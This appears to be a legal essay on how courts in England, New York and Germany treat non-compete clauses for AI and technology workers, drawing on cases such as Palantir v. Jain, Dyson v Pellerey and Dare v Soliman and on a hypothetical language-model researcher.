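Two of these disputes began when several people left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) describes xAI's allegations that eight engineers and executives left in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

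xAI sued Li, a senior engineer, and accused him of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Early in the case, it obtained a temporary order that kept him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. So although California does not enforce non-competes, xAI kept an engineer out of a competitor by alleging that he had taken files. Li denies wrongdoing. xAI was still suing him in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

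In its separate lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, xAI argued that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. It pointed out that the same recruiter had messaged several of the departing employees on Signal, an encrypted app, and that people had downloaded xAI material while negotiating with OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) reports that she thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but that xAI had alleged nothing that OpenAI itself had done. The order against Li had also made the claim harder to bring, because he never started at OpenAI and xAI therefore could not suggest that he had used its secrets there.

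xAI asked for six months to investigate. The judge refused, saying it should have done that before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The new version of the claim focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about its methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, because OpenAI was behind in that area. On 15 June, Judge Lin dismissed the case for good. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, she wrote, and a court could not infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets.

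This is a sensible rule for job interviews, but it leaves a large gap. A laboratory can ask a candidate what she has worked on, and she may reveal a secret by answering well, even if nobody asked for one. Her former employer might have a claim against her, but it would have little chance against the laboratory unless it could show that the laboratory knew or had reason to know that it was receiving a secret.

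Interviews are also an issue in *Apple v. Liu*, which concerns consumer devices rather than the training of AI models. Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, in July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple alleges that the two men used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to learn more from Apple employees during job interviews. Apple also alleges that they taught new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. OpenAI denies this and says Apple is treating ordinary interviews as theft.

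In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction against the use of its secrets. He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device that might contain them, calling that a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

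OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It accuses Apple of obtaining its secrets by rehiring a man who had spent six months at OpenAI, which Apple denies. It also says Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then prevents them from separating their own files from the company's when they leave. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI says this practice helps Apple "trap" employees, 400 of whom have moved to OpenAI. If OpenAI is right, Apple could accuse almost anyone who leaves of keeping its secrets, and fear of a lawsuit might discourage people from moving even without a non-compete.

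Apple has since raised the number of trade secrets it accuses OpenAI of stealing to 481, according to *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets* (Dent, 2026). An Apple spokesperson said in late November that the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (Inquisitr, 2026), so nobody has yet decided how many of the 481 are trade secrets.

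All these lawsuits involve alleged copying or disclosure by particular people. None establishes that a researcher who takes no files and reveals nothing specific must not work for a competitor because of what she knows.

### Could a laboratory claim safety as its own interest?

A laboratory can probably protect a hazardous training method as a trade secret if the method is unpublished and commercially valuable, so it will often have no need to mention safety. Safety matters more when hazardous know-how has little commercial value. For example, no competitor would pay for corrected instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. The laboratory can call the instructions confidential, but if a judge asks what it would lose if they were disclosed, it will have to point to the safety risk.

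No employer appears to have justified a non-compete this way in a reported case. However, courts can recognise new legitimate interests, and they have accepted some unrelated to secrets or customers. In Greig v Insole (1978), the High Court accepted that cricket's governing bodies had a legitimate interest in the proper organisation of the game, although it struck down their bans on players who had joined a rival competition.

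The laboratory would argue that a leak harms it as well as other people. Victims of a cyberattack might sue it, customers might leave, and regulators might restrict its work. The laboratory could also break the law by letting its secrets out, which any employer has an interest in avoiding. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers that hold them against cyberattack.

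These losses are real, but they may be small or hard to connect to a researcher's move. A court would hesitate to hold a laboratory liable for what a stranger did with knowledge that a former employee disclosed in breach of contract. The EU duty concerns models and computers and does not require a company to stop its staff from changing jobs. Damage to the laboratory's reputation is more plausible, but only if people can trace a rival's method back to the laboratory.

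The larger objection is that most of the harm from a leak falls on others. Suppose a leak would cost hospitals £1 billion in cyberattacks and cost the laboratory £10 million in legal fees and lost contracts. A year's ban on a researcher might be reasonable to prevent £1 billion of damage but excessive to save one company £10 million. The hospitals' loss is a harm to the public, and a judge who considered it at this stage would be letting a private company enforce a public interest through an employment contract.

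A laboratory could reply that preventing such harm is part of its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose founding documents commit them to a public benefit as well as profit. A charity that runs a hospital has an interest of its own in its patients' safety, even though the patients would suffer most from a mistake. A safety-minded laboratory could claim the same interest in the safety of people its technology might hurt.

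Safety is probably the laboratory's best argument, but it could justify far too much. A laboratory that believes it is more careful than its competitors could call any help to them dangerous, and so use safety to protect itself from competition. A judge could look for evidence of this in how the laboratory treats its staff. A clause would look like a safety measure if it bound only the few people who know a hazardous method and covered every employer who might misuse it. Ruth's clause would not, because it applies only to her old laboratory's competitors.

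## How wide may the ban be, in kinds of work and in territory?

An employer with trade secrets to protect still has to show that its non-compete clause is no broader than it needs to be to protect them. A clause can be too broad in the jobs it rules out or the territory it covers. Judge Paul Oetken of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York considered both in February 2026, when he ruled on Palantir's request to keep former staff from working for Percepta.

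### The clause in Palantir v. Jain

Palantir sells software that companies and governments use to analyse their data and bring AI into their daily work. Hirsh Jain ran its health business with the US federal government. He left in August 2024 to become chief executive of what became Percepta, an AI company that the venture capital firm General Catalyst was setting up. Radha Jain followed in December. She had been a data engineer and a sales engineer before working on AIP Logic, a tool that lets customers ask language models about their own data without writing code. Joanna Cohen, who had managed several people and been the main contact for a healthcare customer, followed in March 2025.

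Palantir's complaint described the two women as "far from rank-and-file employees", according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Says Top AI Engineers Stole Secrets for ‘Copycat’* (2025), but the evidence of their seniority was mixed. Radha Jain had started on AIP Logic in a junior role, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026) describes Cohen as a junior software engineer.

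Hirsh Jain had not signed a non-compete, but both women had. For twelve months after leaving, they could not work anywhere in the world for a company in the "same or similar business" as Palantir or its subsidiaries if they would "perform the job functions" they had performed at Palantir.

The judge accepted much of Palantir's case. Both women had seen source code and customer information, so he thought Palantir could probably prove a legitimate interest. He found one year reasonable because New York's highest court had accepted eighteen months in BDO Seidman, although for a milder restraint. He also accepted the lack of a territorial limit, because Palantir does business worldwide.

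Judge Oetken objected to the kinds of work the clause ruled out. The contract did not explain what made a business "similar". Palantir had 711 customers at the end of 2024, and its representative could not think of an industry in which it had none. It had described its competitors as including large software companies, government contractors and potential customers that might build their own software. Almost any company that made or used AI could therefore count as a customer or a competitor. The judge wrote that it was unclear "what AI company would not be similar".

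Palantir answered that Percepta was similar because it helped similar customers develop similar AI tools for similar uses. That explanation is circular, and an employee could not have worked it out from the contract. The clause also applied regardless of which part of Palantir's business a person knew, so a developer who had worked only for law enforcement agencies could not have joined a healthcare company.

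The judge relied partly on *Flatiron Health, Inc. v. Tempus, Inc.* (2020). In that case, Judge Victor Marrero of the same court refused to enforce a non-compete against Kenneth Carson, a cancer doctor who had left Flatiron for another health data company. That clause also covered any "similar" business, and Flatiron generally made all its employees sign the same agreement. Judge Marrero ruled after a full trial, so his decision supports the point more firmly than a preliminary ruling would.

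Palantir's best argument was that its clause, unlike Flatiron's, applied only to people doing their old job functions. Judge Oetken agreed that such a limit makes a clause easier to enforce, but Palantir's clause applied to anyone who performed an old function "directly or indirectly, in whole or part". Cohen had managed people, so she could not manage anyone at a similar company, even in an industry she had never worked in. Palantir also said the clause covered every function a person had ever performed there. Someone who wrote code in their first year and then spent several years in marketing still could not take a programming job. By contrast, Papermaster's clause at IBM applied only to competitors of the divisions he had worked in during his last two years.

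When the judge asked which jobs the two women could have taken at Percepta, Palantir suggested only janitor and chief operating officer. He concluded that the clause would bar them from almost any job they had trained for at almost any AI or data analytics company.

Judge Oetken said he would not have enforced the clause in part even if Palantir had asked. Palantir had imposed the clause as a condition of hiring, and there was little evidence about whether it had acted fairly in doing so. New York courts do not usually throw out an entire overbroad restraint, according to *When Blue Penciling Fails to Come to the Rescue*, a note on the Flatiron case by the law firm Kramer Levin. An employer that uses one standard contract for everyone takes a risk if it relies on a judge to narrow the clause later.

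### The orders Palantir did obtain

Palantir had more success enforcing its ban on recruiting staff. It alleged that Percepta had hired at least ten former Palantir employees within months, nearly half of the new company, as Kohler, Neal and colleagues recount in *Non-compete Enforceability in the AI Sector*. In messages with Hirsh Jain about whom to hire, Radha Jain wrote that she was "down to pillage the best devs". The defendants pointed out that nobody named in those messages had joined Percepta, but their contracts also prohibited attempts to recruit. The judge barred Hirsh Jain from recruiting Palantir's employees for twelve months and Radha Jain for twenty-four, both counted from 3 November 2025.

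The judge ordered Cohen to keep Palantir's information confidential and gave the two sides fourteen days to discuss how to identify, return and delete any of it she still had. The documents she had sent herself included a plan of possible AI uses for a major healthcare customer.

The judge refused to enforce her promise not to approach Palantir's customers. It covered anyone who had used Palantir's services in the two years before she left, or had only asked about them, including those she had never dealt with. Palantir also asked him to bar Hirsh Jain from working at Percepta, though Jain's contract had no non-compete. The judge called such a ban disproportionate, since Palantir's staff had not left en masse and there was no egregious theft of secrets.

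This was a preliminary ruling, so the judge was predicting whether Palantir would win rather than deciding the case. *Ex-Palantir Workers Get Trade Secret Suit Sent To Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) reports that on 12 May the judge sent the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears it instead of a court. No later ruling appears to be public, and an arbitrator could take a different view of the clause.

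The ruling also concerned people who built and adapted software for customers, not researchers who train frontier models. Judge Oetken said a ban on joining a "similar" business may be enforceable in a discrete industry if employees can find work in their profession outside it. A frontier AI laboratory could argue that it is in such an industry because only a few companies train the most capable models. A researcher could reply that the laboratory, like Palantir, sells a general-purpose product to almost every industry.

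### What a territorial limit was for

When trade was local, a limit on territory could protect the employer or buyer and still leave the other person a way to earn a living. The baker in Mitchel v Reynolds could take customers from his old shop only if he baked near it, so a ban in Holborn protected the buyer while leaving the baker free to open a shop in Southwark. The area covered by the ban roughly matched the area where he could harm the buyer's business. A local ban could not protect a worldwide business such as Nordenfelt's in the same way.

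Distance does much less to protect a secret, because a competitor overseas can use it just as well. English judges have gradually accepted this, as Mr Justice Snowden explained in *Dyson Technology Ltd v Pellerey* (2015). In *Commercial Plastics v Vincent* (1965), the Court of Appeal struck down a non-compete that could apply worldwide, because the employer operated only in the United Kingdom and had no evidence that it needed protection elsewhere. In *Scully v Lee* (1998), Lord Justice Aldous saw nothing unreasonable in a clause that extended beyond the United Kingdom. He said that business was becoming more international and that national boundaries did not stop confidential information from spreading. In 2005 a High Court judge called a worldwide ban on another Dyson engineer "entirely reasonable".

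Some American courts are still wary of wide territories. In Payscale v. Norman (2026), a Delaware judge dismissed a company's claim to enforce an eighteen-month, nationwide non-compete against a senior sales executive. Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court revived the claim. The supreme court agreed that courts generally disfavour such wide bans on employees, but said the judge had dismissed the claim too early, before hearing evidence about the company's nationwide business and the executive's role in it.

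A territorial limit makes sense for someone who sells a laboratory's services to British hospitals, because those customers are in Britain. It makes little sense for Ruth, who trains language models for a London laboratory whose main competitors are in California. If her non-compete covered only the United Kingdom, she could not join OpenAI's London office, but she could do the same research for OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI would still get her employer's secrets, and the clause would mainly make her relocate.

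Remote work makes a territorial limit harder to apply. Suppose Ruth lives in Cambridge while her manager, her colleagues and the computers that train her models are all in California. A clause against working "in the United Kingdom" probably covers her, because she works there. If she spends the six months of the ban in Lisbon, the clause probably doesn't cover her, even though the job is otherwise the same.

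A laboratory can therefore reasonably leave out a territorial limit. But Ruth, unlike the baker, can't escape a worldwide ban by moving, so how much of her profession stays open to her depends almost entirely on how the clause defines competing work.

### Dyson's electric car

The worldwide clause in Dyson v Pellerey also used the word "similar", but with tighter limits. For twelve months after leaving, Pierre Pellerey, who had designed electric motors for Dyson, could not take part in a similar business so as to compete with the company. The clause covered only businesses that he had been involved in or knew about in some detail, and planned products that he had helped to develop in the previous two years and still knew secrets about.

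Tesla, the electric car maker, offered him a job in March 2015. It wanted his expertise in making motors quieter, which he had gained in his doctoral research and at Renault before joining Dyson. He accepted, subject to getting a visa, and did not tell Dyson. On 27 May his managers told him that Dyson was secretly planning an electric car, and assigned him to it. The car was about four years from production.

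Mr Justice Snowden held that the clause was reasonable. Dyson did not need to be selling cars already, because an established manufacturer that learned of its plans could act to spoil the launch. The worldwide reach was acceptable because the clause covered only business in which Pellerey had been personally involved. The judge also read the words "so as to compete" as excluding purely administrative jobs and small shareholdings. He granted the injunction, and the Court of Appeal upheld it, as Birkett Long's *Enforcing restrictive covenants* (2022) recounts.

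Dyson's clause was narrower than Palantir's because its scope depended on what an employee knew about the business. Palantir's scope depended on the tasks an employee performed, such as coding or managing, which people in the same profession do almost everywhere. A court can connect a limit like Dyson's to trade secrets much more easily.

Dyson's clause can still be harsh. Pellerey had agreed to join Tesla before he knew that Dyson wanted to build a car, and Tesla became a competitor under the clause only because Dyson put him on that project. An AI laboratory with a similar clause could widen a researcher's ban by moving her to a secret project. She would find this hard to challenge under English law, because judges assess a clause as of the date it was signed, and someone who joins a research company can expect to work on new products.

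### Three clauses for a language-model researcher

Suppose Ruth's laboratory is rewriting her six-month non-compete, and New York law will apply to it. In her last year she used reinforcement learning to train models to write software. The laboratory is considering three versions, all worldwide, under which she would promise not to:

- work for any company that develops or uses AI (the any-company clause);
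- work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI (the named-laboratories clause);
- work for any of those five on a research problem that she worked on during her last twelve months (the same-problem clause).

| Ruth's next job | Any-company clause | Named-laboratories clause | Same-problem clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software for a hospital that uses AI | Barred | Free | Free |
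| Recruiting sales staff for Meta | Barred | Barred | Free |
| Building monitors that catch misbehaving AI agents at Anthropic | Barred | Barred | Free |
| Training OpenAI's models to write software | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Training a new company's models to write software | Barred | Free | Free |

The any-company clause would almost certainly fail. It is even wider than Palantir's, which mentioned job functions, and it would bar Ruth from work in which she would have no use for the laboratory's secrets. Adding "competing" before "company" would not help much if the laboratory sells its models to every industry and does not say which companies it considers competitors.

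Under the named-laboratories clause, Ruth would know exactly where she couldn't work. Kohler and colleagues, lawyers advising employers after the Palantir ruling, recommend specific product categories, markets or named competitors instead of general descriptions. But this clause would keep Ruth out of every job at the five laboratories, even one in recruitment, and Judge Oetken was more sympathetic to clauses that apply only to similar roles. He would also want to know whether she could still work in her profession. Universities and smaller companies employ people who train language models, but few of these employers have enough computing power for frontier research. The clause might survive if a judge regarded her profession as machine-learning research, but the five laboratories could have most of the jobs in it if the judge regarded it as training frontier models.

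The same-problem clause has the best chance of being upheld. It applies where the secrets she knows would be most useful, and its twelve-month limit avoids Palantir's mistake of counting everything a person has ever done. Its weakness is that "problem" can be read broadly. If the laboratory argued that her problem was "improving language models", the clause would bar almost all of her usual work, and she would have as little notice of what it meant as Palantir's engineers had. The laboratory could avoid this by writing down the problem when she joins a project and updating the description when she changes projects.

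The clause would also leave a gap, because Ruth may know about other teams' unreleased models from meetings and internal documents. Dyson's contract closed this gap by covering any business the employee knew about in some detail. In a laboratory where researchers can read about most of each other's experiments, that wording could turn the same-problem clause back into a ban on nearly all research at the five laboratories. Restricting who can see each project would reduce that risk.

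The wording matters in England too. If one of the five laboratories was not a competitor, a judge could cross out its name and enforce the rest. The judge could not save the any-company clause by adding a list of competitors.

### When roles change quickly

Employers can reply that narrow clauses are easy to evade. OpenAI could hire Ruth to work on monitoring and ask her a month later to help train its models to write software. Tesla's offer letter to Pellerey allowed the company to change his duties and job title at any time, and Radha Jain's work at Palantir changed several times in about three years. Even if Ruth's job stayed the same, she could advise the team working on her old problem over lunch, and her former laboratory would be unlikely to find out.

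A list of named competitors goes out of date. Radha Jain joined Palantir in January 2020. No list written then could have included Percepta, which went through several names after she signed and did not announce its launch until October 2025.

An employer can fix some of this without banning work at every AI company. It can define the restricted work by what the employee did in the last year, as the same-problem clause does, so that the restriction changes with her role. It can update the list each year, although it may have to offer something in return for a new promise. It can also add a short description that covers new competitors, such as "any company that trains general-purpose language models using more than a stated amount of computing power". That description is much easier to apply than "similar business", though it would miss a small company that had not yet trained anything.

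A clause that bars Ruth from working at named laboratories is easier to enforce than one that bars her from working on the same problem. To enforce the first, her old employer needs to know only where she works, which her new employer will probably announce. To enforce the second, her old employer would have to know what she does there each day, and it would find it harder to stop her from giving advice over lunch. The same-problem clause therefore brings back part of the difficulty that leads employers to ask for non-competes.

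That is a fair argument for some margin around the restricted problem, such as keeping Ruth off closely related projects and out of the team's meetings, but a weaker one for keeping her from building monitors in another department. Her old laboratory could let her start that job if the new employer confirmed in writing what she would work on and agreed to keep her away from the restricted problem for six months. Dyson's contract already required Pellerey to tell any prospective employer about his restrictions before he accepted an offer. If the new employer broke its written promise, the old laboratory could sue it for its own conduct, whereas xAI failed to show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself in its case.

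## How long may the ban last, and does pay make it fair?

Even a narrow ban, such as one that keeps Ruth off her old research problem, would be unreasonable if it lasted ten years. When an employer relies on trade secrets to justify a ban, how long the ban may last depends mainly on how long those secrets would stay useful to a rival. Lawyers call this period the information's shelf life, and after it ends, the ban protects the employer only from competition.

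### Shelf life in the English courts

In *Dare International Ltd v Stephen Soliman & Anor*, Mr Justice Sheldon (2025) had to decide whether a one-year non-compete was too long for two energy traders. Dare is a London firm that trades energy derivatives with its own money. Stephen Soliman ran its propane and naphtha desk, and Ashley Hikmet ran its crude oil desk. Both accepted jobs with Dare's main rival, Onyx. Their contracts barred them from competing for twelve months after they left, during which Dare would pay their base salary.

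The judge considered separately how long each of Dare's interests needed protection. He found a year far too long to protect its trading relationships, because brokers earn money from whoever is trading and would soon get to know a successor. He also found it too long to protect the stability of the workforce, so he refused to enforce Dare's twelve-month bans on approaching its trading contacts and recruiting its staff. But he found a year reasonable to protect confidential information, so the only restraint he upheld was the non-compete clause, which was the harshest.

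Some of that information went out of date quickly. The desks' trading positions changed every day, although Dare could expect to hold a few of them for more than a year. Its pricing ratios and formulas, which came from considerable research, stayed fairly stable, and the traders used them so often that they would probably remember them. The judge also thought Dare would need at least a year to replace the trading tools whose workings the two men could describe to Onyx.

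Following an earlier case, he said a court is likely to reject a restraint only if a "much less far-reaching" one would have given adequate protection. He did not ask whether eleven months would have been enough. This test gives employers some leeway, so Ruth's laboratory could probably defend a six-month ban if five months would have been enough, but not if one month would have been.

The traders pointed out that junior colleagues used the same methods and had only six-month bans. Sheldon answered that senior traders were better able to understand and memorise the information and use it for a competitor. DeepMind could use the same argument to defend its bans, which are reportedly longer for senior researchers. The argument is weaker in a laboratory where a junior researcher runs the experiments and remembers the exact settings, while the senior researcher remembers only that the settings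 worked.

Google's statement that its contracts match market standards would not settle the matter either. A Dare executive said that several other firms had bans of twelve months or more, but the judge gave the claim little weight because Dare produced no supporting documents.

Since English judges assess a clause as of the date the worker signed it, an employer has to predict how long its secrets will stay valuable when those secrets may not exist yet. Jump Trading, an algorithmic trading firm, tried to avoid this problem in its contract with Damien Couture, a quantitative researcher in London. The contract barred him from competing for zero to twelve months and let Jump choose the length within twenty business days of his notice. He had already spent twelve months on garden leave, according to BDBF's *Unusual and onerous non-compete restriction is potentially enforceable*, so he could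 have been kept from competing for two years in total.

BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Jump's lawyers said some of its information stays valuable for over two years. Couture's lawyers said he could never have retained the code behind Jump's trading models. That is also relevant to duration, because a secret that nobody can remember doesn't justify a ban, however long the secret stays valuable.

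The High Court thought the clause might be enforceable but refused an early injunction because Jump had waited too long to ask. The parties settled during the trial, so the question is still open. Berry and Francis, barristers at a chambers that acted in the case, criticise such clauses in *Murky and unchartered waters* because the worker cannot know when signing whether there will be a ban, and other employers may hesitate to make an offer to someone who can't give a start date. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Simler had suggested that the clause might not differ much from a fixed twelve-month ban, since any employer can choose to waive part of a ban.

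An AI laboratory could use a variable clause sensibly, choosing one month for a researcher whose work it had just published and a year for one who had just planned its next model. But an employer could also put twelve months in everyone's contract and defend it by pointing to the shorter periods it might have chosen.

### Fast-moving fields in New York

*DoubleClick Inc. v. Henderson*, decided in New York by Justice DeGrasse (1997), concerned two executives of a company that sold advertising space on about 75 websites. While still employed there, David Henderson and Jeffrey Dickey had planned a competing company, and a draft business plan on Henderson's work laptop contained DoubleClick's figures for visits and sales at those sites. DoubleClick asked the court to keep them from competing for at least a year. The judge ordered six months because internet advertising was changing so fast that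 what they knew would probably lose most of its value within a year.

Henderson had never signed a non-compete, and it was unclear whether Dickey's applied. The judge based the order on evidence that they had misused trade secrets and been disloyal to their employer. He thought six months was enough for two people he had good reason to distrust, although he allowed DoubleClick to ask for more time if it could show good cause. A researcher who has taken nothing could reasonably ask why her ban should be longer.

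Two years later, Judge Pauley (1999), in *EarthWeb, Inc. v. Schlack*, cited that decision when he found a one-year non-compete too long. Mark Schlack had managed the content of EarthWeb's websites for computer professionals for eleven months. The judge noted that the industry was changing quickly and that Schlack's success had depended on keeping up with daily changes online. EarthWeb was also about to rebuild its software, so his technical knowledge might soon be obsolete. Duration was only a secondary reason for the ruling, because the judge had already found that the clause did not cover Schlack's new job.

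Soon after the decision, the law firm WilmerHale saw signs that courts, which had routinely enforced one-year bans in most businesses, were becoming more sceptical of them in industries where knowledge dates quickly. But no general rule followed. Papermaster's one-year clause kept him from Apple in 2008, at least until the parties settled, and Judge Oetken thought a year reasonable for Palantir's engineers in 2026. Hogan Lovells' *The Two Faces of Inevitable Disclosure* points out that technical work can help an employer get an injunction, because expertise is harder to separate from secrets, but can also lead the court to shorten it.

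These results differ largely because the workers had different kinds of knowledge. Henderson and Schlack knew about prices, customers and plans for websites, while Dare's traders knew formulas that had stayed useful for years. A researcher who argues in court that AI moves fast will therefore need to show that her particular knowledge goes out of date fast.

### How long do training secrets last?

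Some of Ruth's knowledge will lose its value at a predictable time. A plan to release a model in March is worth little to a rival in April. But a training recipe may stay valuable until another laboratory publishes it or finds a better one, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

One example suggests this can happen within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI did not publish the training method in detail. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming, and described how it had trained the model. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

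The four-month gap is a poor estimate of how long the secret lasted. OpenAI was using the method before it released the model, so the ideas had been secret for longer. OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, which would have made the work easier. A rival that has found the core ideas may still want the exact settings, which can save it many failed experiments.

A laboratory's publication policy may be better evidence of how long its information needs protection. If DeepMind lets competitors read about a method after a six-month embargo, it would struggle to justify barring the method's inventor from joining a competitor for a year to protect the same information. DeepMind could reply that it never publishes its most valuable methods.

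### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the commercial value of a secret to a leading rival halves every *h* months. After *T* months, the share of the value left is

2^(−*T*/*h*)

The table illustrates how much of its value a secret keeps over time if that value halves every four months or every eight. Courts do not calculate duration this way, and real secrets can lose all their value in a day.

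| Months since the researcher last saw the secret | Halves every 4 months | Halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 77% |
| 6 | 35% | 59% |
| 9 | 21% | 46% |
| 12 | 12.5% | 35% |

Ruth last saw her laboratory's work on 1 January, when it sent her home on garden leave, so her knowledge loses value during those months too. When she can join the rival on 1 October, nine months later, it has lost 79% of its value at the faster rate and 54% at the slower one.

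A ban protects the employer most in its early months. At the faster rate, the secret loses 65% of its original value in the first six months and another 23% in the next six. The second half of a year-long ban therefore protects the employer much less than the first, but burdens the researcher at least as much.

The result also depends heavily on how fast the value falls, which nobody knows. If a judge thought a ban should end when a quarter of the value was left, it would last eight months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. The laboratory has most of the evidence about which rate is right, and an interest in choosing the slower one.

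### When the danger outlasts the commercial value

The formula measures what a secret is worth to a leading competitor, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Suppose Ruth knows a cheap way to train a model that can break into computer networks. A year later, the leading laboratories have better methods, and at the faster rate her secret has lost seven-eighths of its commercial value. It is still at least as dangerous, because a criminal group that has never trained such a model could use it, and might find it easier to use if the necessary computing power had become cheaper.

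A ban whose length depends on commercial value would therefore end while the method was still hazardous. Extending it for several more years would be hard to defend as protection for the laboratory's trade secrets, because by then the secrets would have little value to competitors. The extension would also keep Ruth out of ordinary research at careful companies.

The danger can also end before the commercial value does. If Ruth knows a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals, the companies affected may fix their models within weeks, but her laboratory's system for finding such weaknesses could remain commercially valuable for another year. In that case, commercial value would justify a ban long after the danger had passed.

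### What the worker loses

A longer ban also harms the worker more. In Schlack's case, Pauley thought enforcement would cause significant hardship, because a year away from the internet industry was "several generations, if not an eternity". The industry's fast pace therefore weakened the employer's case by making Schlack's knowledge less useful to a competitor and his absence more damaging to his career.

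A worker still has to provide evidence of hardship. Henderson and Dickey told the court that they were the only earners in their families, but DeGrasse said they had not shown what financial hardship an injunction would cause. In the Dare case, Sheldon saw no hardship that would justify refusing an injunction. The traders would still receive their base salary, Onyx was keeping their jobs open, and their skills were "unlikely to atrophy".

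A frontier researcher might have a stronger case on the last two points. Ruth can keep up with published work from home, and she won't forget how to program. But she can't run large experiments without a laboratory's computers, and she will miss the unpublished results that her colleagues discuss every day. If those results go out of date as fast as her old employer's secrets, a ban long enough to make the secrets stale will also leave Ruth behind. She may also lose the new job. Onyx was willing to wait for its traders, but an AI laboratory that needs someone to plan a training run in May might not hold the job open until October.

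English courts have recognised that some workers need to practise their skills. In William Hill v Tucker (1998), a bookmaker wanted to keep a senior spread-betting dealer at home on full pay during his notice period, but his contract did not give it that power. The Court of Appeal refused to allow it, partly because the dealer's skills needed frequent exercise. Employers responded by writing garden leave into their contracts, so a researcher today will usually have agreed to it in advance.

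### What garden leave and compensation change

Garden leave removes most of the financial hardship, although the Employment Lawyers Association notes that the contract may let the employer withhold benefits other than salary. Courts have enforced garden leave in technology as well as finance. In Symbian v Christensen (2000), a sales executive at a mobile phone software company resigned to join Microsoft without giving the notice his contract required. Personnel Today's *Clauses that can keep business from rivals* reports that the court kept him out of Microsoft for the six months of his notice period. Paid absences can be much longer in quantitative trading. The London research firm G-Research put a data scientist on garden leave for a year after he resigned in March 2025 to join Citadel Securities, according to a High Court judgment published by the National Archives.

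Employers often subtract garden leave from the non-compete that follows. The Employment Lawyers Association warns that those who don't risk losing the non-compete, because the total period may be unreasonable. Dare's contract subtracted only garden leave taken immediately before the job ended. Sheldon held that this did not make the non-compete invalid, because an employer need not promise to subtract garden leave at all. But when deciding whether to grant an injunction, Sheldon could consider the time the employee had already spent away from work.

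The two traders had different outcomes under the same clause. Soliman had been genuinely ill throughout his notice period and had done nothing for Onyx. By the judgment he had been out of the market for more than fourteen months, so the judge refused an injunction. Hikmet had been well enough to work, had helped Onyx prepare for his arrival, and had given it confidential information. The judge enforced his ban until July 2025 and added a month to cancel the head start. In all, he was to be away from trading for about eighteen months.

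German law requires payment after the job ends too. Heise notes that a non-compete there is binding only with compensation, and that the ban can last no more than two years. Under the German Commercial Code, the employer must pay at least half of what the worker was earning. The worker can meanwhile take a job that does not compete, and the employer can generally reduce its payments only if they and the new salary together exceed 110% of the worker's old income. For someone like Ruth, this could be better than garden leave on full salary.

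The amount depends on what counts as pay. Suppose Ruth earns £150,000 a year in salary and £250,000 in shares, so she would normally receive £200,000 over six months. Base salary alone, which Dare paid its traders, would give her £75,000. The German minimum would give her £100,000 if the shares counted and £37,500 if they did not. In 2022, Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that shares promised by an employer's parent company generally do not count unless the employer itself took on the obligation. That could matter a great deal to researchers whose employers belong to American technology groups.

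Compulsory payment also gives employers a reason to use non-competes sparingly. A company that must pay the former employees it keeps out of work is unlikely to impose a non-compete on a receptionist. The effect on a frontier AI laboratory would be smaller. If the laboratory believes a researcher could save a competitor £5 million in failed experiments, it will gladly pay her £200,000 to stay away for six months.

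### Does full pay make the ban fair?

There is a serious argument that pay makes the ban fair. Frontier researchers are well paid and know when they sign that they may have to wait before joining a competitor. If the employer replaces everything they would have earned, including shares, they lose no income and get months of free time, which some would welcome. The employer pays to protect its own secrets, so it has a reason to end the ban as soon as protecting them is no longer worth the money.

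Full pay makes a ban much fairer than an unpaid one of the same length, but the ban may still be unfair. EarthWeb offered to pay Schlack his full salary for a year if he would write monthly columns from home and represent the company at public events. Pauley mentioned the offer in a footnote but still found that a year out of the industry would be a significant hardship.

For a researcher, the lost time may matter more than the money. If she spends a year at home, she cannot later recover the experiments she would have run or the credit for a discovery another team made in the meantime. Her next employer will judge her partly on recent work, and she will have none. A competitor that wants her badly enough can make up for lost salary with a signing bonus, so income may be the easiest loss to repair, even without compulsory pay.

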